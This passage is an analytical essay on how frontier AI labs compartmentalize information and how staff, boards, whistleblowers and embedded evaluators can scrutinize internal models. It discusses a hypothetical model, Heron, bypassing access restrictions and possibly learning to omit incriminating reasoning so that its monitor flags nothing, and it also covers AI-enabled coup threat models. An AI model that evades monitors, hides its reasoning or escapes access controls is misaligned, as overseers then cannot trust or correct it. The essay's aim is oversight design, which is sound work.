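These accounts come from people with interests in the dispute. Musk owns a competing AI company, Zilis works for his company Neuralink, and the directors who dismissed Altman have reason to defend that decision. Altman testified that he believed he was trustworthy, and OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Still, the evidence that the board was excluded from the ChatGPT launch is fairly strong, because two former directors described it separately. The reason for the exclusion is less clear. Executives may have been avoiding oversight, or may not have expected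 the product to matter much.

None of these accounts mentions a compartment. Executives could keep the directors from learning about ChatGPT just by not telling them, and OpenAI did most of its tightening of internal access from 2024 onwards. The crisis is therefore good evidence that people with formal authority over a chief executive can depend on that person for information, but it isn't evidence that compartments cause the dependence. Compartments could plausibly make it worse, because a director who hears little from the chief executive can ask employees what is going on, and employees inside an information tent might have to refuse to answer.

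### Why nearly all the staff backed Altman

By the end of Monday 20 November, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft. They demanded that the three directors still holding out resign and reverse the dismissal, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

Most of the OpenAI employees who demanded the board's resignation knew very little about its reasons for removing Altman. They wrote that they had "unexpectedly learned" of the decision and that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations, according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The leadership team had questioned the directors and negotiated with them. It was also behind the plan to reinstate Altman, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers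 Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. So employees presumably heard much of the case against Altman from executives who wanted him back.

OpenAI's employees could reasonably treat the board's silence as a sign that its evidence was weak. Suppose an employee initially thinks the board is equally likely to have strong or weak evidence, and expects it to publish strong evidence 80% of the time and weak evidence 20% of the time. If the board publishes nothing, the chance that its evidence is strong falls from 50% to 20%. But if lawyers would have stopped the board from publishing either kind of evidence, the chance stays at 50%. Employees had no good way to tell whether lawyers had stopped the board.

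More information might not have changed many minds. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, voted as a director to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter, according to PYMNTS. Murati had taken concerns about Altman's management to the board, yet 中国企业家杂志 reports that she was the first to sign. She later testified that she was worried about the company "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times. Someone can distrust a chief executive and still think dismissing him would destroy the company. Loyalty, pay and pressure from colleagues may have persuaded others.

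The episode doesn't clearly support either critics or defenders of compartmentalization. Within four days, employees helped to reverse a decision that only the board was entitled to make, which shows that a lab's staff can have great power without access to the facts. But they used it to restore the person whose candour was in dispute, and most of them didn't know what the directors thought he had concealed. The board's own secrecy was the main reason employees were uninformed that weekend. If the directors were right about him, secrecy led hundreds of people to defend the wrong side, and if they were wrong, the employees chose the right side by luck.

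Employees were better informed when they opposed Greg Brockman's political donations. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages, that on 1 June 2026 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave them a preview of a blog post on AI policy.

### What happens when AI does the research

A need-to-know rule gives people access only to the information their work requires, so fewer people have access as AI models take over more of the work. Suppose 200 researchers need to know part of a training method to do their jobs. If AI models take over nine-tenths of those jobs, only 20 people still need to know it. This can happen without the company tightening its rule or anyone planning it.

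AI companies openly want to automate their research. Altman has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher by March of 2028", and Amodei has reported that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's code, as Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Automation might shrink the group with access to the best models, but this is still speculative. A company might instead move its researchers to checking the AI's work, which would give them a new reason to know about that work.

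Automation would also weaken the threat of mass resignation that worked in November 2023. If 747 people had left, OpenAI would have had almost nobody to build its next model. A company whose models do most of the research could lose the same number and continue. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar point about organised labour and adds that companies could train AI systems not to strike.

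#### Exclusive access to an internal model

Stix and colleagues describe three ways a company can give its staff access to a model it has built: to everyone, to selected teams, or to only a handful of people such as the executives. If only a handful have access, few people know how capable the model is, and strict non-disclosure agreements would leave little meaningful oversight. Stix and colleagues don't know how common each arrangement is, because companies publish little about internal deployment.

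In one of Stix and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps without having planned to. Stix and colleagues consider this conceivable partly because companies fear leaks, and restricting access to prevent theft could leave the model in the hands of a very small group.

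Stix and colleagues also estimate how fast such a group could pull ahead. They assume that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so a lab can reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. If an internal model raises the yearly gain to ninefold, the lab makes two normal years' progress in one, since 3 × 3 = 9. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would give a 27-fold gain in a year.

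These numbers are assumptions. The argument depends on software improvements needing no new data centre, which means that people outside the lab, and employees outside the project, might see no sign of them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, examines whether a few people could use advanced AI to seize control of a country. Its concerns are AI workforces that obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to AI abilities such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

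According to Davidson and colleagues, exclusive access could develop inside a company in two steps. First, as models become more dangerous, the company restricts which employees may use the models' full abilities. This ordinary compartmentalization may be sensible, but the chief executive can demand unmonitored access on the grounds that it will make the chief executive more productive or reduce the company's legal liability. Second, AI takes over the research, so the employees who used to need the best models no longer do, and senior leaders may be the only people left with access.

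Such leaders could have a very large AI workforce. Davidson and colleagues expect the biggest AI company to have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. The human brain's equivalent is poorly known, with estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. Even a million AI workers who never resign or talk to reporters would make a leader much less dependent on human staff.

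Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that all three dangers required AI much more capable than AI at the time. They made no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power. AI has advanced a great deal since, but there is no known case of a lab executive using exclusive access in this way. Events support only the early steps of the argument from today's access rules to a coup, which are that companies keep some models to themselves and restrict what many employees can see.

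#### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks well-meaning leaders could also abuse such a position. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, he imagines leaders who are afraid to give up control because they might stand trial for earlier reckless decisions. They ask their AI how to avoid that.

He also lists decisions that the small group would face. Should the company's AI always be honest, or lie when a lie seems to serve the greater good? If executives and the government disagree, whom should it obey? May the security team use it to identify leakers? What should the company do if the AI's research reaches politically inconvenient conclusions? Technical expertise helps with parts of these questions, but no test result could settle them. Executives have no special claim to be right about them, so excluding other people's judgment matters even if the executives understand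 the technology perfectly.

Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the White House what they are doing, partly for their own protection. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already approved it would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Government involvement would then add powerful people to the group without giving outsiders a better way to check its decisions.

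Secrecy can also hide a project from the people with authority to intervene without hiding it from a rival. Kokotajlo says the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He forecasts that China would probably learn about a secret AGI project too, while the American public would not.

### What AI researchers expect labs to do

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had done so before, and most of the others were academics. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could significantly speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep the models internal, four expected a public release, and six gave a more qualified answer, for example that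 it would depend on the company.

They mentioned these reasons most often:

| Reason | Number of interviews |
|---|---|
| **For keeping the models internal** | |
| Releasing them would help competitors | 12 |
| The company needs its limited computing power for its own research | 10 |
| Outsiders could copy or misuse them | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
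| The government would intervene | 7 |
| The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
| Customers would find valuable uses that the company couldn't | 4 |
| The secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

One former frontier lab researcher used a rough calculation to explain the choice between using computing power internally and selling it to customers. If $100,000 of computing does work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries, the company loses money by selling that computing for much less than $1 million.

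These are opinions from a small, non-random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk may be unusually interested in the subject. The researchers also used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers into categories. In their abstract, they report a higher count, 17 of 25, for participants who expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced models for internal use. The count may be higher because the question was looser, since someone can expect companies to hold more back without expecting them to release nothing.

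The interviewees called a model "internal" if its company withheld it from the public. If everyone at the company can use the model, thousands of people may still be able to judge how dangerous it is. The study therefore supports the forecast that outsiders will know less, but provides little evidence about whether most employees will also know less. Concern about concentrated power, whether in a company, a country or a smaller group, came up in six of the 25 interviews.

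Participants from frontier companies offered some evidence against the charge. One researcher was impressed that leaders "talk openly" about the risks of AI that improves itself and encourage staff to think about them. Others also reported regular internal discussions. Discussing possible dangers openly doesn't give everyone the test results for a particular model, but it makes employees more likely to ask for them.

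### What could keep leaders in check?

If nobody at a company is allowed to see inside every compartment, the company can approve a model that anyone with all the facts would reject, as the three teams did in the earlier example. Defenders of compartments can therefore fairly say that good judgment requires a few people who see everything, but this doesn't justify letting those people decide who may check their work. OpenAI's board was meant to be a separate check, but its directors' testimony suggests that such a check achieves little if executives control what the board hears.

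Employees can resign or talk to the press, and both have happened often enough at AI companies that executives have to take them seriously. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on "pacing the frontier", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that October. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct that had seemed normal a month earlier could now get people fired. They also denied being the source of a leak. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to an alleged "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*.

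An employee can leak only what they know, and one who resigns gives up the chance to learn more. But people inside a very small project may have more bargaining power than the average employee, though only until AI can do their jobs. If only ten people know how to run the project and four of them refuse, the chief executive has a serious problem.

Competition gives companies a strong reason to release models, and a release lets the public and the rest of the staff see some of what the leaders already knew. A startup founder whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought secret models were less likely than people assume, because labs have to show investors growing revenue and "Holding a model back is expensive". This has mostly held so far. But another participant pointed out that a lab could keep a powerful model to itself and sell cheaper models trained to imitate it. Customers would then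 pay for the company's research without seeing its best model. Competition also gives executives no reason to reveal their plans or the terms of a deal.

Regulators can't easily fill the gap. Users, outside researchers and journalists all produce information about public models, but Kwon and Casper point out that this information is missing for internal ones. They compared four sets of US and European rules as of January 2026. California's and New York's laws cover internal use, but they rely on companies' own summaries of risk and have no mechanism for independent verification. A proposed US federal law would allow enforcement only once a company releases a system. A regulator under these rules would be in much the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2022, who learned about ChatGPT from social media.

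Wide access can be dangerous in itself. Suppose a model could help carry out a major cyberattack, and each person with unrestricted use of it has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year. With 2,500 users, the chance of at least one serious misuse is about 22% a year. With 30, it is about 0.3%. The probabilities are invented, but the risk does rise with the number of users, and even the people most worried about concentrated power accept this. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access to advanced internal models according to need, possibly with security clearances.

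A company can follow that advice and still tell the rest of its staff how the model performed in tests, with the most dangerous details removed. The calculation also leaves out that a chief executive with unmonitored access can do more harm than a typical engineer, and that fewer people are in a position to object. Anthropic's policy recommends that controls on internal use cover even the chief executive. Limits that exempt senior leaders reduce the risk of misuse by ordinary employees but leave the leaders with the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

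## Can a lab protect its secrets and still get informed dissent?

Employees can often judge a decision if they know what a model does and which risks remain, so a lab could share this information with most of its staff and keep the training recipe inside a compartment.

### What to tell staff and what to leave out

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what companies should reveal about models they use for sensitive internal work such as AI research. They wrote the list for regulators, auditors and the public, but most of it would suit employees too. It covers a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the rules on who may use it. Some of the items are usefully specific, such as how long the model runs without a person steering it, what share of the changes to the training system an expert reviews,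 and whether anyone has tried to make the model fool its monitors.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to let a new model, code-named Heron, run experiments on its research servers. A summary for all staff might divide the facts like this:

| Shared with all staff | Kept inside the project |
|---|---|
| Heron finishes about half of two-day programming tasks; the current model finishes half of half-day tasks | Training recipe, model design and computing budget |
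| It would run unsupervised for up to eight hours, and experts would review 40% of its changes to training code | Which parts of the training code it would work on |
| The monitor flagged nothing in 500 test runs | The test questions and the monitor's design |
| Testers twice got Heron to bypass an access restriction; one fix held and the other didn't | The steps the testers used |
| The safety team wants a delay and the research team doesn't | Who said what in the meeting |

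An engineer on another team could use the left-hand column to argue that the lab should wait for a second fix or review all of Heron's changes instead of 40% of them. A rival who stole the page would learn roughly how good Heron is but not how to build it.

Information about how good a lab's internal models are has some value to a rival. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors may speed up their own work if they learn that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal models. They suggest publishing only high-level figures, delaying the release of some facts, and giving the most sensitive ones to auditors or regulators in confidence. A lab could similarly give its staff rounded numbers.

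The Heron summary fails if the training method made its evidence unreliable. Suppose the trainers rewarded Heron for written reasoning that the monitor didn't flag. Heron may have learned to behave well, or it may have learned to leave the incriminating parts out of its reasoning. A reader who sees that the monitor flagged nothing can't tell which.

Suppose the monitor never flags a safe model, and an employee initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron is dangerous. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous models, a clean result cuts that chance to about 2%. If Heron has learned in training to evade the monitor, so that the monitor would catch a dangerous Heron only 20% of the time, a clean result cuts the chance only to about 17%.

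The summary left out the fact that the lab used the monitor's verdicts in training. The lab could tell staff this in one sentence while revealing very little of its training method. A sensible rule would require summaries to include any feature of the training that could make the test results misleading, and would have someone who knows the training method, but didn't write the summary, check for omissions.

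A lab can also share part of a contract and keep the rest secret. Staff judging a military deal need the exact wording on permitted uses, as OpenAI's employees did, but they don't need the layout of the customer's network.

### Anthropic's three versions of one report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2026) appears to contain the most detailed public rules of this kind. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its released models and on any internal model it thinks adds significantly to certain catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 was the latest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

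The August 2026 report described two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, labeled Model 1 and Model 2, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Researchers were already using the more capable Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview. The company also raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the safety case as numbered claims and includes a section on their limitations, so a critic can challenge a particular step. Anyone inside or outside the company could learn all this without seeing how Anthropic trained either model.

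The report also included embarrassing news. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded a verdict from its February report as a result. This is good evidence that the reports aren't just publicity. It also shows a limit of any summary, because even an unredacted copy of the February report would not have revealed the gap if its writers didn't know about it.

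Under the RSP, different readers get different versions:

| Reader | What Anthropic promises to share |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| All regular-clearance staff | A minimally redacted report |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board | The report, the executives' decision and the internal feedback |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | The report, minus anything it must remove for legal reasons |
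| The public | A redacted report that discloses each redaction |

Until July 2026, all regular-clearance staff were supposed to get the full report. Anthropic explained that some facts might be both important to its risk assessment and "highly sensitive to the point of meriting greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. So the policy now allows Anthropic to withhold from most employees some of the evidence they would need to check its conclusions.

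Amodei put Anthropic's workforce at 2,500 in February, so 200 people would be 8% of it. At the earlier illustrative leak rate of 0.2% a year per person, a report with 200 readers has a 33% chance of leaking within a year, and one with 2,500 readers has a 99% chance. At 0.02%, which may be more accurate given how rarely Amodei's notes to staff have become public, the chances are 4% and 39%. At either rate, limiting the report to 200 readers makes a leak much less likely and still leaves many potential critics.

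How useful those critics are depends on who they are, and the policy doesn't specify how Anthropic picks them. Two hundred people drawn from many teams would probably include someone inclined to object to almost anything, but a group of the same size made up of managers and people who wrote the report might not. The choice also matters for outsiders, because Anthropic expects the people with full copies to object if they think the redactions have made the public version misleading.

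#### Where an objection goes

Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about developing or releasing the models. They then pass their decision, the report and the feedback to the board and the trust.

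Szilard's petition would have fared better under this procedure, since the feedback reaches people who can question the decision, though normally only after the executives have made it. The board and the trust must approve a report in advance only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because competitors' models exist anyway. The policy doesn't require the executives to answer the feedback or publish it.

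Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The RSP has no matching guarantee for complaints about the chief executive. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. Anthropic says that in early 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help someone in a compartment who can't ask a colleague about a worry.

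This channel covers only breaches, and a bad decision can comply fully with the policy. The yearly outside audit has the same limit because it checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

#### Has feedback changed a decision?

Anthropic clarified two passages of the policy in April 2026 after readers commented on them, and described the changes as minor. In July, after further discussion, it revised its threshold for automated AI research.

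A much larger decision came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that he wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. Some employees had told Mills much the same thing earlier that month. They may have persuaded Amodei, but the timing is weak evidence of that because he had been arguing publicly for a slower pace since September.

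Anthropic could make staff influence easier to see by publishing the main objections to each Risk Report, without names, alongside the executives' replies. Employees would then know whether someone had already made their argument and how leaders had answered it.

#### When the public version says less than the private one

Anthropic's public Risk Report in August 2026 said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two but called a figure above two plausible.

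The public learned of the difference because Anthropic had shown the private version to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

The number matters because one way to cross the RSP's threshold for automated research is for the rate of AI progress to double, with automated research plausibly explaining much of the increase. Crossing that threshold makes an outside review compulsory if the public report is also heavily redacted. An employee with the private figures could have made a strong case that Anthropic was close to the threshold, while one who had read only the public sentence would have struggled to do so.

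METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. A lab should hope for this kind of informed dissent, in which an outsider accepts its main conclusion but disputes an important step in the reasoning.

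### What other labs promise their staff

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, takes a different approach. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said employees could request a summary of a model's test results and of the recommendation from OpenAI's internal safety group, with limits for highly sensitive information. This could work well for employees who already have a question, but it helps less if they don't know the model exists.

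OpenAI also updated its whistleblower policy in 2026, and The Information wrote in its headline that OpenAI had outdone Anthropic. OpenAI had more to fix, because it had required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, or lose equity they had already earned. This became public in May 2024. OpenAI has since dropped the requirement, and Anthropic's RSP rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns.

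The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has company bodies, such as the AGI Safety Council, review plans for handling a dangerous capability. This provision doesn't commit the company to showing the evidence to other staff.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. It calls for internal and external audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The commitments are voluntary, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) notes. These measures would give auditors and directors more information, but ordinary employees would benefit only if some of it reached them.

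In 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that supports people who report problems at AI companies, asked the labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. One unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information.

### What whistleblower law protects

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law is inadequate because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

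The signers asked companies to commit not to forbid or punish criticism about risk, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked for commitments to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets, and not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The last request is the most controversial, because it would let an employee decide that the public interest outweighs the company's secrecy.

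Legislators have gone part of the way:

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or fix the problem |
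| The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that act | Workers in the EU, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, serious dangers a company has failed to address, and security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress |

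SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The act's main weakness is the narrow definition in the first column. Its special protection may not cover a product engineer who comes across an alarming result, because assessing such risks isn't part of the engineer's job. Older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, but that doesn't help much if the danger doesn't break any law.

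OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. That worry makes more sense for public disclosures than for private ones. Since 2016, US federal law has allowed a person to reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The attorney general's office could leak the secret, but it isn't a competitor. RAND even includes whistleblower protection among the measures for a fairly basic level of security.

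None of these laws gives employees a right to see internal information. If Heron's trainers used the monitor's verdicts as rewards and told nobody outside the project, an engineer on another project has nothing to report to the attorney general. The engineer can't easily act on a rumour either, because SB 53 requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real.

Compartments also cause difficulty when a danger becomes apparent only after several people combine what they know. In the earlier release example, the two worrying facts that each team knew might not amount to a "specific and substantial danger", although all six together would. If a covered employee tells a colleague, SB 53 protects the employee only if that colleague is also covered and has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It may not protect two researchers from different compartments who compare notes.

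The EU directive goes furthest on access. It shields whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Its preamble gives the example of someone who reads files they don't normally use in their work. An employee in Dublin who opened a document outside their project and found evidence of a breach might therefore have a defence. That loosens the need-to-know rule a little after the fact, but it doesn't help if software blocks the file, and hacking past the block could be a crime.

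### Other ways to share restricted information

The figures below are for the imaginary company with ten secrets, 30 people who know each secret, and a 0.2% annual chance that any one of those people leaks. The ratings in the last column are judgments, since nobody has tested these designs against one another.

| Design | Leak risk | Likely gain in scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Five staff reviewers cleared for every compartment | Each secret's annual risk rises from about 6% to 7%; a 1% annual chance that a reviewer leaks | High, if executives can't choose or remove them |
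| Six outside inspectors for eleven weeks | About 0.25% over the visit, plus the risk from any notes they keep | High on safety; low on deals and plans |
| Secrecy that expires after a set time | Close to certain in the end, so suitable only for secrets that have lost their value | Moderate, and mostly too late for the original decision |
| Public reports on internal models | Certain for whatever the report contains | Moderate to high, depending on the detail |

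#### Reviewers cleared across compartments

In the three-team example, someone who could read all the reports would have rejected the release. Reviewers with that access could tell the rest of the staff "we have seen everything and two of the five of us oppose release" without revealing any results. That would give employees better evidence than an executive's assurance that anyone with the facts would agree. The reviewers wouldn't usually need the recipe, so a leak from one of them would do less harm than the table implies.

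Anthropic has done something similar on a small scale. Its Alignment Stress-Testing Team wrote an internal review of a 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, and Anthropic gave an unredacted draft of that review to METR (2025). Letting an outsider read an internal critique makes it harder for the company to suppress.

Reviewers would be easy to identify if something leaked, and they might come to enjoy their privileged access too much to risk losing it. Fixed terms would reduce both problems. If staff elected the reviewers from people who had passed a security check, executives couldn't fill the places with allies. The reviewers would also have to consider whether to go ahead, because the Los Alamos colloquium showed that technical exchange alone isn't enough.

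#### An independent inspector

Anthropic began to try a version of this in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. In October Anthropic said it was giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

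According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can redact confidential details but can't veto METR's conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators wrote that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

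METR's right to disclose that redactions existed, and whether its findings depended on them, is an important part of the design because it tells readers who can't check the evidence how much of it is missing. In an earlier review, METR (2026) also read the full report and judged whether the redactions were justified. A lab could do the same for its own staff by asking an inspector whether the version that regular-clearance employees received would mislead them.

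Inspectors could also help dissenters directly. A researcher in a compartment could get a second opinion without breaking the rules by asking an inspector who has access to the project. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, and look for blind spots. Whether a nervous employee would confide in an evaluator depends on whether managers can find out who talked.

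Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model do so too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using the model internally. The risks also depend heavily on the company's procedures, which a test of the model can't reveal. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound. It applies equally to employees who first see a model at launch.

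Funding is a weak point because an inspector who finds too much might lose a very large client. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. There are also no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

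A law could fix some of this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for US legislation. Anthropic's current commitment to them is voluntary, and the company could change its mind.

#### Time limits on secrecy

A lab could let access restrictions lapse after, say, a year unless someone outside the project renews them and gives a written reason. The main benefit would come before the restrictions lapse, because an executive writing a summary today would know that hundreds of colleagues may compare it with the full record next year.

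At the illustrative rate, a secret opened to 1,000 people will probably leak within a year, so a company should release only what rivals are likely to have worked out already. Rivals may work out many training methods quickly. If the story about o1 is true, OpenAI hid a method from its staff while believing that its competitors knew it, and a review date might have exposed the contradiction. Governments set much longer limits. The US normally declassifies historically valuable records automatically after 25 years, which would be too late to inform a debate about an AI model.

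#### Telling outsiders about internal models

Public reports reach every employee, whatever their clearance, so when a reported fact appears in the press, suspicion doesn't fall on the few who already knew it. Under the RSP, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, of the kinds the policy covers, than the models it has already analysed publicly. The company decides when it has reached that conclusion, which weakens the requirement.

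Official rules give labs a lot of discretion over what they disclose. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use a model internally, and SB 53 requires regular summaries of risk, but Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies which facts to include or make public. They propose that companies report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, along with roughly how many employees can use a model and how senior they are. Disclosing who has access in this way would reveal almost nothing secret, and it would let staff and outsiders see how small the group of people in a position to object had become.
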